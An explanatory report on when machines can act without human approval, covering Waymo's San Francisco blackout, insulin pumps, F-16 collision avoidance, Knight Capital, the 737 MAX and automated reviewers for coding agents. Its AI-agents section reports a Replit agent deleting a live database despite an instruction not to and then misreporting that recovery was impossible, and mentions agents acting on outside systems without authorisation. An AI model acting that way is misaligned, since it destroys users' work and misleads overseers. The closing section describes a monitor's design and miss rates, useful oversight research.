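On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes this check as a precaution from the company's early deployment that had worked in smaller power cuts.

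Waymo gave its account to the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing the following month. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, using records from the transport, fire and emergency departments. The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
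| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 15:00 | Waymo begins to recall some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

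The cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, and most crossings went well. But Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer between noon and 11 pm, among 829 cars that spent time in the affected area. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The county's transport authority reports that someone had to retrieve at least 63 cars (SFCTA, 2026). It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which confuses the number of stops with the number of cars.

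The filing doesn't show how many of these stops were waits for confirmation, and Waymo says heavy traffic and other drivers' behaviour caused some of them. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company at first withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the disruption came from the queue.

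The city found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one of them for 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks its records miss many incidents because staff were dealing with the emergency, but it warns that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

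Emergency dispatchers, who had to ring a Waymo hotline to get a car moved, also faced a queue. They made 31 calls totalling 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The power cut had overloaded both the staff who responded to the cars and those who took calls from the emergency services. The problem had already occurred in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls during another emergency without getting an effective response.

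Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the cars' immediate behaviour, since they waited as Waymo had designed them to. But the design was part of the problem, because the cars' cautious behaviour depended on prompt answers from people, and Waymo had kept that arrangement as its fleet grew.

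Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out. Cars there no longer need to contact remote staff at dark lights, according to a Waymo director quoted by Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The company told the city that it had improved hotline training and set up a system for ranking operational problems. In May 2026, Waymo submitted further information on rider safety during disruptions after the regulator's staff requested it, according to CPUC (2026).

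These changes should help in another power cut, but a different emergency could cause every car to send a different query. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them.

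### Groups of AI agents

The fan-out formula also applies to AI agents. Suppose a coding agent works for 12 minutes and its result takes 3 minutes to review. One person can keep five such agents busy. If a new version does the same work in 2 minutes, the fan-out falls below two. The reviewer still checks 20 results an hour, so the faster agents produce no more checked work than the slower ones.

Agents that work together also produce more text for a person to check. The five-agent system that Passi and Singh described exchanged 7,230 words to answer one question. At 240 words a minute, reading the exchange would take half an hour.

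Information can get lost when one agent hands work to another. On an office server, one agent might list folders that nobody has opened for a year and note that a manager should check them. A second agent receives only the list and deletes everything on it. Someone who reviews only the second agent will see it follow its instructions correctly. If each handoff independently has a 95% chance of preserving a condition like the manager's check, the condition has only about a 77% chance of surviving five handoffs.

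Other errors are visible only in what the agents do together. Ten purchasing agents might each place a sensible order for the same spare part and leave the company with ten times what it needs. During the San Francisco power cut, some robotaxis blocked others, according to Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. Stopping was a cautious choice for each car, but together they jammed the street. A blocked car can't move until the one in front does, so staff who handle each car separately may answer requests in the wrong order.

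Whether anyone can stop such a failure depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three situations. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can halt them all. If several organisations share a platform with agreed rules, each can halt only its own. On the open internet, there may be no common rules and no central authority to enforce them. An office whose purchasing agent deals with a supplier's sales agent may therefore see only its own agent's part in an error and be able to halt only that agent.

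Some of this framework rests on observation, since organisations already use agents to process documents, serve customers and write production code, and some agents deal with unknown parties online. The prediction that agents will increasingly interact across company boundaries extrapolates from these uses. Reid and colleagues also warn that oversight may saturate faster than people can intervene, as part of a list of AI safety concerns that they extend to groups of agents. This is plausible given how queues behave, but it hasn't been measured. They acknowledge gaps in the evidence on how these systems fail, so their framework is a better guide to who could act on a failure than to how likely one is.

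### What to do when requests outrun reviewers

Grouping requests lets one decision settle many cases. When Waymo marks a region as blacked out, a single decision replaces a separate confirmation at every dark signal. Grouping suits surges well, because the requests in a surge often share a cause. But a wrong decision affects the whole group. During the power cut, police directed traffic at some junctions, so treating those junctions as four-way stops would have been wrong. An office manager who approves 40 deletions at once could likewise miss one folder that should be kept.

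Ranking by consequence gets urgent cases answered first but adds no capacity. Suppose 3 of the 29 requests an hour are urgent and the reviewer drops everything else for them. They are resolved in just over 2 minutes on average, while the other 26 take about 67. This is worthwhile if the ranking is right, but Olsen and Goodrich warn that a poor ranking can be worse than taking each machine in turn. If the system ranks robots by lack of progress, one with a broken wheel will stay at the top of the list, even if the best decision is to abandon it. Ranking also needs information that the machine may lack, such as whether a car waiting at a dark signal is holding up an ambulance. In San Francisco, that information was stuck in the telephone queue.

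Limiting how many agents run reduces the load. If each agent sends a request every two hours and does other work while it waits, 58 agents send 29 requests an hour and 40 agents send 20. Running about a third fewer agents cuts the average delay from an hour to 6 minutes, but less work gets done. A limit based on an ordinary day also won't prevent a backlog when all the agents send requests at once, and a limit imposed during an emergency may come too late. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged, and the cars already on the streets still had to get off them.

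The most dependable protection is a safe state that the machine can reach without a person's help, so that a longer queue for help doesn't cause more harm. For a car, parking at the kerb is usually safe but stopping in the middle of a junction is not, and Waymo eventually directed its fleet to pull over. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, so it should finish or undo the move first. People still have to collect the parked cars and restart the agents, but they can do it at their own pace. Where no safe state exists, as for an aircraft in flight, the number of machines per person has to be set for the worst case, when they all need help at once.

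## How has fully automated control performed?

Fully automated control has worked well in narrow jobs where the machine can measure its progress and faults usually do no harm. It has failed badly where a machine kept acting on wrong information and only a person's quick response could stop it. The strongest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can randomly assign people to automated or ordinary treatment.

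### Insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to dose themselves. Too little insulin damages the body over time, and too much can make a person lose consciousness. A closed-loop system handles much of the dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it without anyone's approval.

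The declared goal is a glucose range, usually 3.9 to 10.0 millimoles per litre, and researchers score a system by the share of time the wearer's glucose stays in that range. If the sensor fails, the pump typically returns to a preset background dose of insulin and alerts the wearer. This is safe for a while, but a preset dose doesn't adjust for a meal or a run.

Most automated insulin systems are hybrids. They adjust the background dose automatically, but the wearer announces each meal, usually by entering the grams of carbohydrate, and the pump gives a larger dose called a bolus. The systems need these announcements because food can raise glucose faster than injected insulin lowers it, so a program that waits for the sensor to show a rise starts too late.

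Hybrid closed-loop insulin systems clearly help control glucose. *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a six-month randomised trial of one of them, Control-IQ, in 168 people aged 14 or over. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with the system, a gain of 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. Both groups had a sensor and a pump, but only the first had automatic dosing, which probably made the difference. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven trials and found a similar gain of 11.75 percentage points, though no significant fall in dangerously low glucose during the day.

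The wearer's meal announcement doesn't have to be precise. In *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery*, 43 people aged 12 to 20 spent three months choosing from preset meal sizes and three months counting carbohydrates. Their glucose was in range 69.9% of the time with preset sizes and 70.7% with carbohydrate counting.

Fully automated insulin systems don't require users to announce meals. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults* tested such a system in 26 people with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis. Each person used the automated system and their usual insulin treatment for separate periods, in random order. Their glucose was between 5.6 and 10.0 millimoles per litre 52.8% of the time with the automated system and 37.7% with usual treatment. The difference is 3.6 hours a day (plausible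 range 1.9 to 5.3), but glucose was still outside those limits almost half the time with the automated system. Participants spent very little time with dangerously low glucose on either treatment. According to the review *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, one person had a severe low during the automated period, but the program wasn't running when it happened.

This trial doesn't compare a machine with a person who has the same information, because during usual treatment participants wore a sensor but couldn't see its readings. Daly, Boughton and colleagues (2023), in *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*, also hid the readings from people on standard treatment. Such trials show that the whole package of sensor, pump and program beats ordinary care, which matters to a patient choosing between them, but not how much of the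 gain comes from taking the person out of the loop.

The evidence for dropping meal announcements in type 1 diabetes is weaker. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a camp study in which 16 adolescents spent three days each with exact, rough and no announcements. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three periods, but the study was too small to detect a modest difference. In *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, 17 adults ate a standard meal without announcing it. They were in range for only 40% of the eight-hour session with standard insulin and 49% with a faster type, a difference that could be due to chance. The study had no announced meal for comparison, so it can't show how much an announcement would have helped.

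The wearer of a hybrid system reports meals that the sensor can't detect yet, and the system handles the dosing. This division of labour is useful, and because the wearer doesn't check the system's decisions, it avoids most of the problems with approval prompts described earlier.

### Pulling up for an unconscious pilot

Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which doesn't wait for the pilot's approval because the pilot may be unconscious. Hard turns can drain blood from the pilot's brain, and the aircraft may then dive into the ground before the pilot wakes. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's projected path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and gives control back to the pilot.

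The system has a narrow goal and a narrow operating envelope. It keeps a flyable aircraft from hitting the ground, but it can't help one that has lost its engine. Its closest equivalent to a safe state is a climb, which gives the pilot time to recover. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override the system but doesn't have to do anything for it to work. It is therefore a human-on-the-loop system that becomes fully automated if the pilot loses consciousness.

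*Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes cockpit video of one such rescue, the fourth the Air Force had confirmed. The aircraft fell 13,000 feet within seconds, according to the SOFREP headline *17,000 to 4,000 in a matter of seconds*.

Auto GCAS acts only at the last moment. In an early rescue reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, it pulled an aircraft out of a steep attack dive a split second before impact. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that acted sooner would constantly interrupt them. An alert pilot would normally pull up before it acts, so it rarely overrides a pilot who is in control.

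Before the Air Force adopted the system, testers flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a system has no failures in n independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. For 1,670 pull-ups, that limit is 0.18%, or about one in 557. The estimate covers only situations like those the testers chose.

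The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 and 13. Without a randomised comparison group, each rescue rests on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy to make when the pilot is unconscious in a dive. These counts can't give a success rate because they leave out needless pull-ups and crashes that the system failed to prevent. The laboratory also states that 75% of F-16 deaths occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. Together, these figures imply that the system could prevent about 73% of F-16 deaths, but this is an estimate of its potential.

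### Driverless taxis

Waymo's cars are the largest public test of full automation. The passenger's destination is the declared goal, and the company decides which streets the cars may use and in what conditions. Remote staff can advise a car but are not expected to prevent crashes. The safe state is to be parked at the side of the road, but some cars failed to reach it during the San Francisco power cut and blocked traffic.

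By June 2026, Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At the human rate, the same distance would have produced about 841 more such crashes. Crashes that caused a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent.

The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Because companies had to report even trivial bumps, while people often don't report real crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. The answer was yes or possibly for only 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million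 miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and about the same as the human rate in Austin, where the cars had driven little.

The two sources agree on the overall reduction in injury crashes, but they disagree widely about how often people crash.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars, Waymo's figures | Human drivers, Waymo's figures | Waymo cars, Teoh and colleagues | Human drivers, Teoh and colleagues |
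|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 1.42 |
| All locations | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is more than five times as high as the one Teoh and colleagues used. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, which raises the police figure by 47%. It also gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and left out minor Waymo crashes to account for unreported human ones. The two sources also cover different years. Waymo's adjustment for location is reasonable, because driving downtown is riskier than driving in a suburb, but the result depends heavily on it. Comparing Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 with the lower benchmark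 gives a reduction of 47% instead of 90%, which is still large.

Empty cars also make driverless systems look safer in the injury figures. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the effect on crash severity. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the first figure to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This single-author preprint compares how severe crashes were and can't show how often they happened. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which an airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent. Empty seats therefore probably don't explain most of the reduction.

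Another objection is that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating that average doesn't make a car safe. Professional drivers would be a more demanding comparison. Miller (2026), in the newsletter Changing Lanes, quotes and disputes a claim by the group Impact NYC that Waymo has a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's for-hire cars. Waymo says no public data allow a full comparison with taxi drivers.

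It is also too early to compare rates of fatal crashes. The human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, we would expect 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one in three chance of the same result.

Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a human remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car, which had been right to stop, drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. An assistant's mistake did not cause every such violation. Most of those under investigation came after Waymo had changed its software to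 prevent them, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

A good record under one set of operating conditions may not carry over to another. All the crash figures above exclude freeways. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered active construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company then stopped driving on freeways throughout the US while it worked on a fix. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from cars entering closed lanes. Stopping freeway driving was the right response, and Waymo could do it while keeping its cars on the streets where they had a good record.

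### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on trades it never meant to make. Its order router, a program that sends customers' orders to stock exchanges, had a clear declared goal, to buy or sell the number of shares each customer wanted. It was meant to split large orders into smaller ones and send them out until it reached the total, but that day it didn't stop. The US financial regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), explains why. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

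The router still contained an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That program used to count the shares it had traded and stop when the order was complete. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the system and didn't test the old program again. In July 2012 a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. A marker on certain orders started the new code on the seven updated servers but started the old program on the eighth.

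Without its counter, the old program treated every order as unfilled and kept trading. Similarly, a thermostat whose thermometer stuck at 17 °C would keep the heater on however hot the room became. By comparison, the seven updated servers handled the same kind of order correctly.

While processing 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

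Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or stop the trading. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the old program, but the emails weren't designed as alarms, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to the router, so trading continued. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy.

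Staff then tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old program too. Staff had forty-five minutes to act, which is long for a failure of this kind, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

Disconnecting was the safe option because it would have cost far less, though it would have left some customers' orders unfilled. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the account's $2 million limit in under a second, so an automatic stop at that limit could have prevented nearly all of the loss. A person could not have noticed the breach, understood the problem and ordered a stop that quickly.

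### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. On each plane, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

Boeing had added MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when its wings met the air at a steep angle. The program adjusted the tail to lower the nose, and it operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a false reading could activate it during a normal climb, when it wasn't needed.

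MCAS had no safe state that it could enter by itself. Boeing relied on the pilots to recognise the problem, correct the tail's position and, if necessary, switch off the motor that moved it. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report found that this depended on federal guidance that assumed pilots would react within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. MCAS moved the tail at 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so the tail would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in ten. MCAS could also start again five seconds after the pilot had corrected it.

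The MAX gave pilots no spoken command to follow, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual. Four seconds might be enough to follow a clear instruction, as TCAS allows pilots five seconds to respond to a spoken command. The faulty sensor also set off other warnings, and the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that Boeing hadn't tested how pilots would respond to all of them at once.

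The flight before the first crash offers an informal comparison, because the same aircraft had the same fault. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor and landed safely. The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. In the second crash, the pilots did switch off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail's manual wheel far enough. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Crews could sometimes rescue the aircraft, but not reliably enough for a design that needed a rescue within seconds.

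Boeing's redesign addressed each of these failures. MCAS now compares readings from the two sensors and stays off if they differ too much. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't move the tail further than pilots can counter by pulling back on the controls. Pilots no longer have to diagnose a bad sensor before the aircraft becomes hard to control.

### AI agents

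Engineers could have tested MCAS with a false sensor reading because it had one main input and one kind of action. The range of conditions in which an AI agent can operate safely is much harder to define or test because its possible tasks and actions are so varied.

An agent can go wrong in ordinary use, as one from the company Replit did in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had spent several days building an application with it and had told it to make no further changes without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that erased the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

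The account comes mainly from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The goal was open-ended because Lemkin was deciding what he wanted as the application took shape. His instruction to stop making changes existed only as text for the model to interpret, like the one that Summer Yue's email agent lost, and Replit's agent still had permission to alter the live database. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which limits the damage even when a model ignores its instructions. Lemkin could return to a safe state by restoring earlier data, although the agent's false report could have stopped him from doing so.

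One incident isn't enough to estimate how often agents do this, and there is no good comparison group. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its agents' actions appeared irreversible, but that figure doesn't measure how many of those actions did harm, or how often a person doing the same work would have made a similar mistake.

Testing can't easily fill the gap. By the rule of thumb used for Auto GCAS, a developer who wanted 95% confidence that an agent destroys data in fewer than one task in 10,000 would need about 30,000 test tasks without a failure. The result would apply only to similar tasks, and the developer might have to repeat the tests after changing the model or giving it a new tool. Waymo also updates its software, but the streets and the rules of the road remain much the same.

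In 2026, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had acted on outside systems without authorisation. Developers paused some training, and OpenAI shelved a planned release.

### What separates the successes from the failures?

The clearest difference between the systems that worked and those that failed is how they behave when their information is wrong or missing. An insulin pump that loses its sensor returns to a preset dose. Knight's router kept trading after it lost its count, and MCAS kept acting on a sensor that the aircraft's other sensor contradicted. Speed doesn't explain the difference, since Auto GCAS acts in less time than MCAS did. Human involvement doesn't explain it either, because Knight's staff were watching and the 737 MAX had two pilots at the controls.

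A system is therefore a good candidate for full automation if it meets these conditions:

- It can measure progress towards its goal and detect when that measurement is unreliable.
- It has shown that it works in the conditions where it operates, and something other than its own judgement keeps it within them.
- A limit outside the part that might fail caps the harm it can do before anyone responds.
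- It can reach a safe state without help, or people have enough time to help, as measured in realistic tests.

Replit's agent met none of these conditions fully, although the backup made the agent's mistake recoverable. An agent with a narrower job could meet them much better. For example, an agent that may only compress logs on a copy of the office server's files has a measurable goal and can't destroy the originals. The conditions also allow people to contribute information, as wearers of hybrid insulin pumps do.

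Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that a system's benefits exceed its harms, and a few cases can't show how much each condition matters. The cases are also a biased sample, because companies are more likely to keep using systems that work, and researchers can study only systems that stay in use or reach a trial. Crashes helped to end the driverless programmes of Uber, whose car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, and of Cruise, whose car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Most of the companies still operating don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that there is no common standard for comparing their safety claims.

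This kind of selection can make lucky companies look safe. Suppose 20 companies run equally risky fleets, and each has a 10% chance every year of a crash that closes it down. After five years, about 12 will remain, all with clean records, though their cars are no safer than those of the eight that closed. Waymo has now driven too many miles for luck to explain its low rate of injury crashes, but that evidence applies to Waymo, and a new company would need data from its own cars.

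## Can a machine do the checking instead?

A machine can reliably check another machine when engineers can define the danger as something measurable, such as the distance to an obstacle, but it is less reliable when the check depends on what a person meant. Aircraft and nuclear plants have used automatic checks of physical limits for decades. Automated reviewers for AI agents are new, and they also have to judge people's intentions.

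### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is a way to safely use a capable controller that engineers can't prove is safe. The best-known design, Simplex, pairs this complex controller with a much simpler one that engineers have verified and that does little except keep the system out of danger. A monitor watches the system and switches to the simple controller while the system can still recover.

The computer scientist Lui Sha calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that is unverified and a slow one that is proven correct. The fast program runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it reorder the items but not add, delete or change any. A short check then tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program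 takes too long, the slow one does the sorting, so the result is always correct however bad the fast program is.

A vehicle's monitor can reject a steering command if the simple backup controller couldn't recover afterwards, even though it usually can't determine whether the command is the best one available. On the same principle, the Boeing 777's normal flight software is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions that its backup can handle. The normal software is new and complex, while the backup uses control rules from the older 747.

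The unproven controller can also be a person. Sha's example is a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers by pressing a button. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to prevent an overdose however often the patient presses. Auto GCAS, the system that pulls F-16s out of dives, checks the pilot the same way.

### Working out when to brake

Suppose a driverless van is travelling at v = 20 metres per second (72 km/h), steered by software that nobody has proved safe. The simple controller can only brake in a straight line, slowing the van by a = 5 metres per second every second. The brakes take t = 0.5 seconds to respond. The van's stopping distance is

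v·t + v² ÷ 2a = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

If the monitor checks the road ten times a second, the van can travel another 2 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to switch to the simple controller when an obstacle is 52 metres away. If the van were travelling at half the speed, the monitor could wait until the obstacle was 16 metres away.

As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a monitor has to check that the system still has a safe way out, not just that it is undamaged. A van travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from a wall, hasn't hit anything but can no longer stop in time.

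By the same calculation, if a remote supervisor took three seconds to react, the van would travel another 60 metres in that time, so it would have to raise the alarm 112 metres from the obstacle. Many of those alarms would concern obstacles that the main software was about to avoid anyway.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers used to calculate it. On a wet road the van might slow by only 2.5 metres per second every second, which doubles the braking distance to 80 metres and moves the switching point to 92 metres. A monitor set for a dry road would brake at 52 metres, and the van would hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second (51 km/h). *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) likewise concludes that a safe switching rule depends on how well engineers know the conditions from which the simple controller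 can recover.

Engineers could assume the road is always wet, but the van would then brake needlessly on dry roads. People don't tolerate many needless interventions. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot predicted that a single unnecessary pull-up would lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out how late the system could act, engineers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They then designed it to act about 1.5 seconds before it would be too late.

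### Why reactors don't wait for operators

A nuclear reactor's protection system can shut the reactor down without needing the operators' approval. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, it inserts the control rods, which stop the chain reaction, before conditions exceed the fuel's limits. The fuel still gives off heat after shutdown, so emergency cooling often has to start automatically too.

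Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects automatic protection against any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) explains that power reactors are complex and can fail in many ways, so operators need time to detect a fault, diagnose it, plan a response and carry it out. The safety systems need enough capacity, such as cooling water, to work unaided until operators can act. Operators can handle less urgent tasks if the plant's owner shows that they have enough time.

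Under ONR's principles, operators may start a safety system whenever they think it necessary, but they should be unable to "negate a correct safety system action". This makes sense because an unnecessary shutdown mostly just loses electricity generation, whereas cancelling a necessary one can destroy the reactor.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows what can happen when operators can remove protection. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the plant's steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape as steam. The control room light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut.

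Emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, no instrument measured the water level around the core, so the operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that controls the pressure. That level was high, and to avoid filling the tank completely, they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The core overheated and partly melted, but the release of radiation was small and had no detectable effect on health.

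If the operators had left the pumps running, the core would have escaped serious damage even with the valve stuck open. Their mistake was understandable because their training had emphasised the danger of a full pressurizer, more than 100 alarms had sounded, and their instruments supported the wrong diagnosis. Operators at another plant had made a similar mistake in 1977, but nobody had passed a clear warning on to Three Mile Island. The automatic pumps could work without a diagnosis because adding water was right whatever had caused the leak.

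Preventing overrides altogether would create another risk, because a person may be the only one who can stop a safety system that responds to a false reading, as on the 737 MAX. ONR's principle protects a correct safety action, but operators in an emergency may be unable to tell whether an action is correct. Removing the override is therefore reasonable only if an unnecessary safety action does little harm and the system can detect its own faulty sensors. Hobbs and colleagues mention a navigation failure that could make Auto GCAS roll an aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground. To prevent this, the system tests its components and doesn't intervene if one it needs has failed.

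### How Claude Code's auto mode works

An automated reviewer for a coding agent has to judge what a command would do and whether the user agreed to it. For an instruction like "clean up old branches", this can't be calculated the way a stopping distance can. Anthropic's auto mode, which lets Claude Code work without asking the user to approve each step, makes the judgement in stages.

Fixed permission rules come first. They let the agent read files and edit the project, and users can add narrow rules, such as one allowing a program that formats code. Auto mode suspends broader rules that would let the agent run any command, because they would exempt the most dangerous actions from review. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of suspended rules is bound to be incomplete.

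A fast filter then gives each remaining action only a yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. The reviewer has more than twenty default rules about what to block, covering destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing other people's review.

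A blocked agent can try a safer approach, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue the reviewer into a bad decision. In its tests, a reviewer that saw everything did worse at spotting overreach.

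### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic measured false rejections on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work with Claude Code, and missed errors on 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. The table also gives the value of each kind of review under the cost formula, using the earlier deletion example, in which a harmful action loses 60 and a sound one gains 10.

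| | Overreaching actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Value per action if 10% are harmful | Value per action if 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% | 4.84 | −0.28 |
| Fast filter and second judgement | 17% | 0.4% | 4.94 | 0.46 |

The second judgement lets more harmful actions through but removes nearly all the needless blocks, which matters most when harmful actions are rare. If only 1% of actions are harmful, the fast filter alone would do more harm than good, while the full pipeline would still be worthwhile. With these values, the pipeline would be worthwhile, before running costs, as long as more than about one action in 1,250 was harmful.

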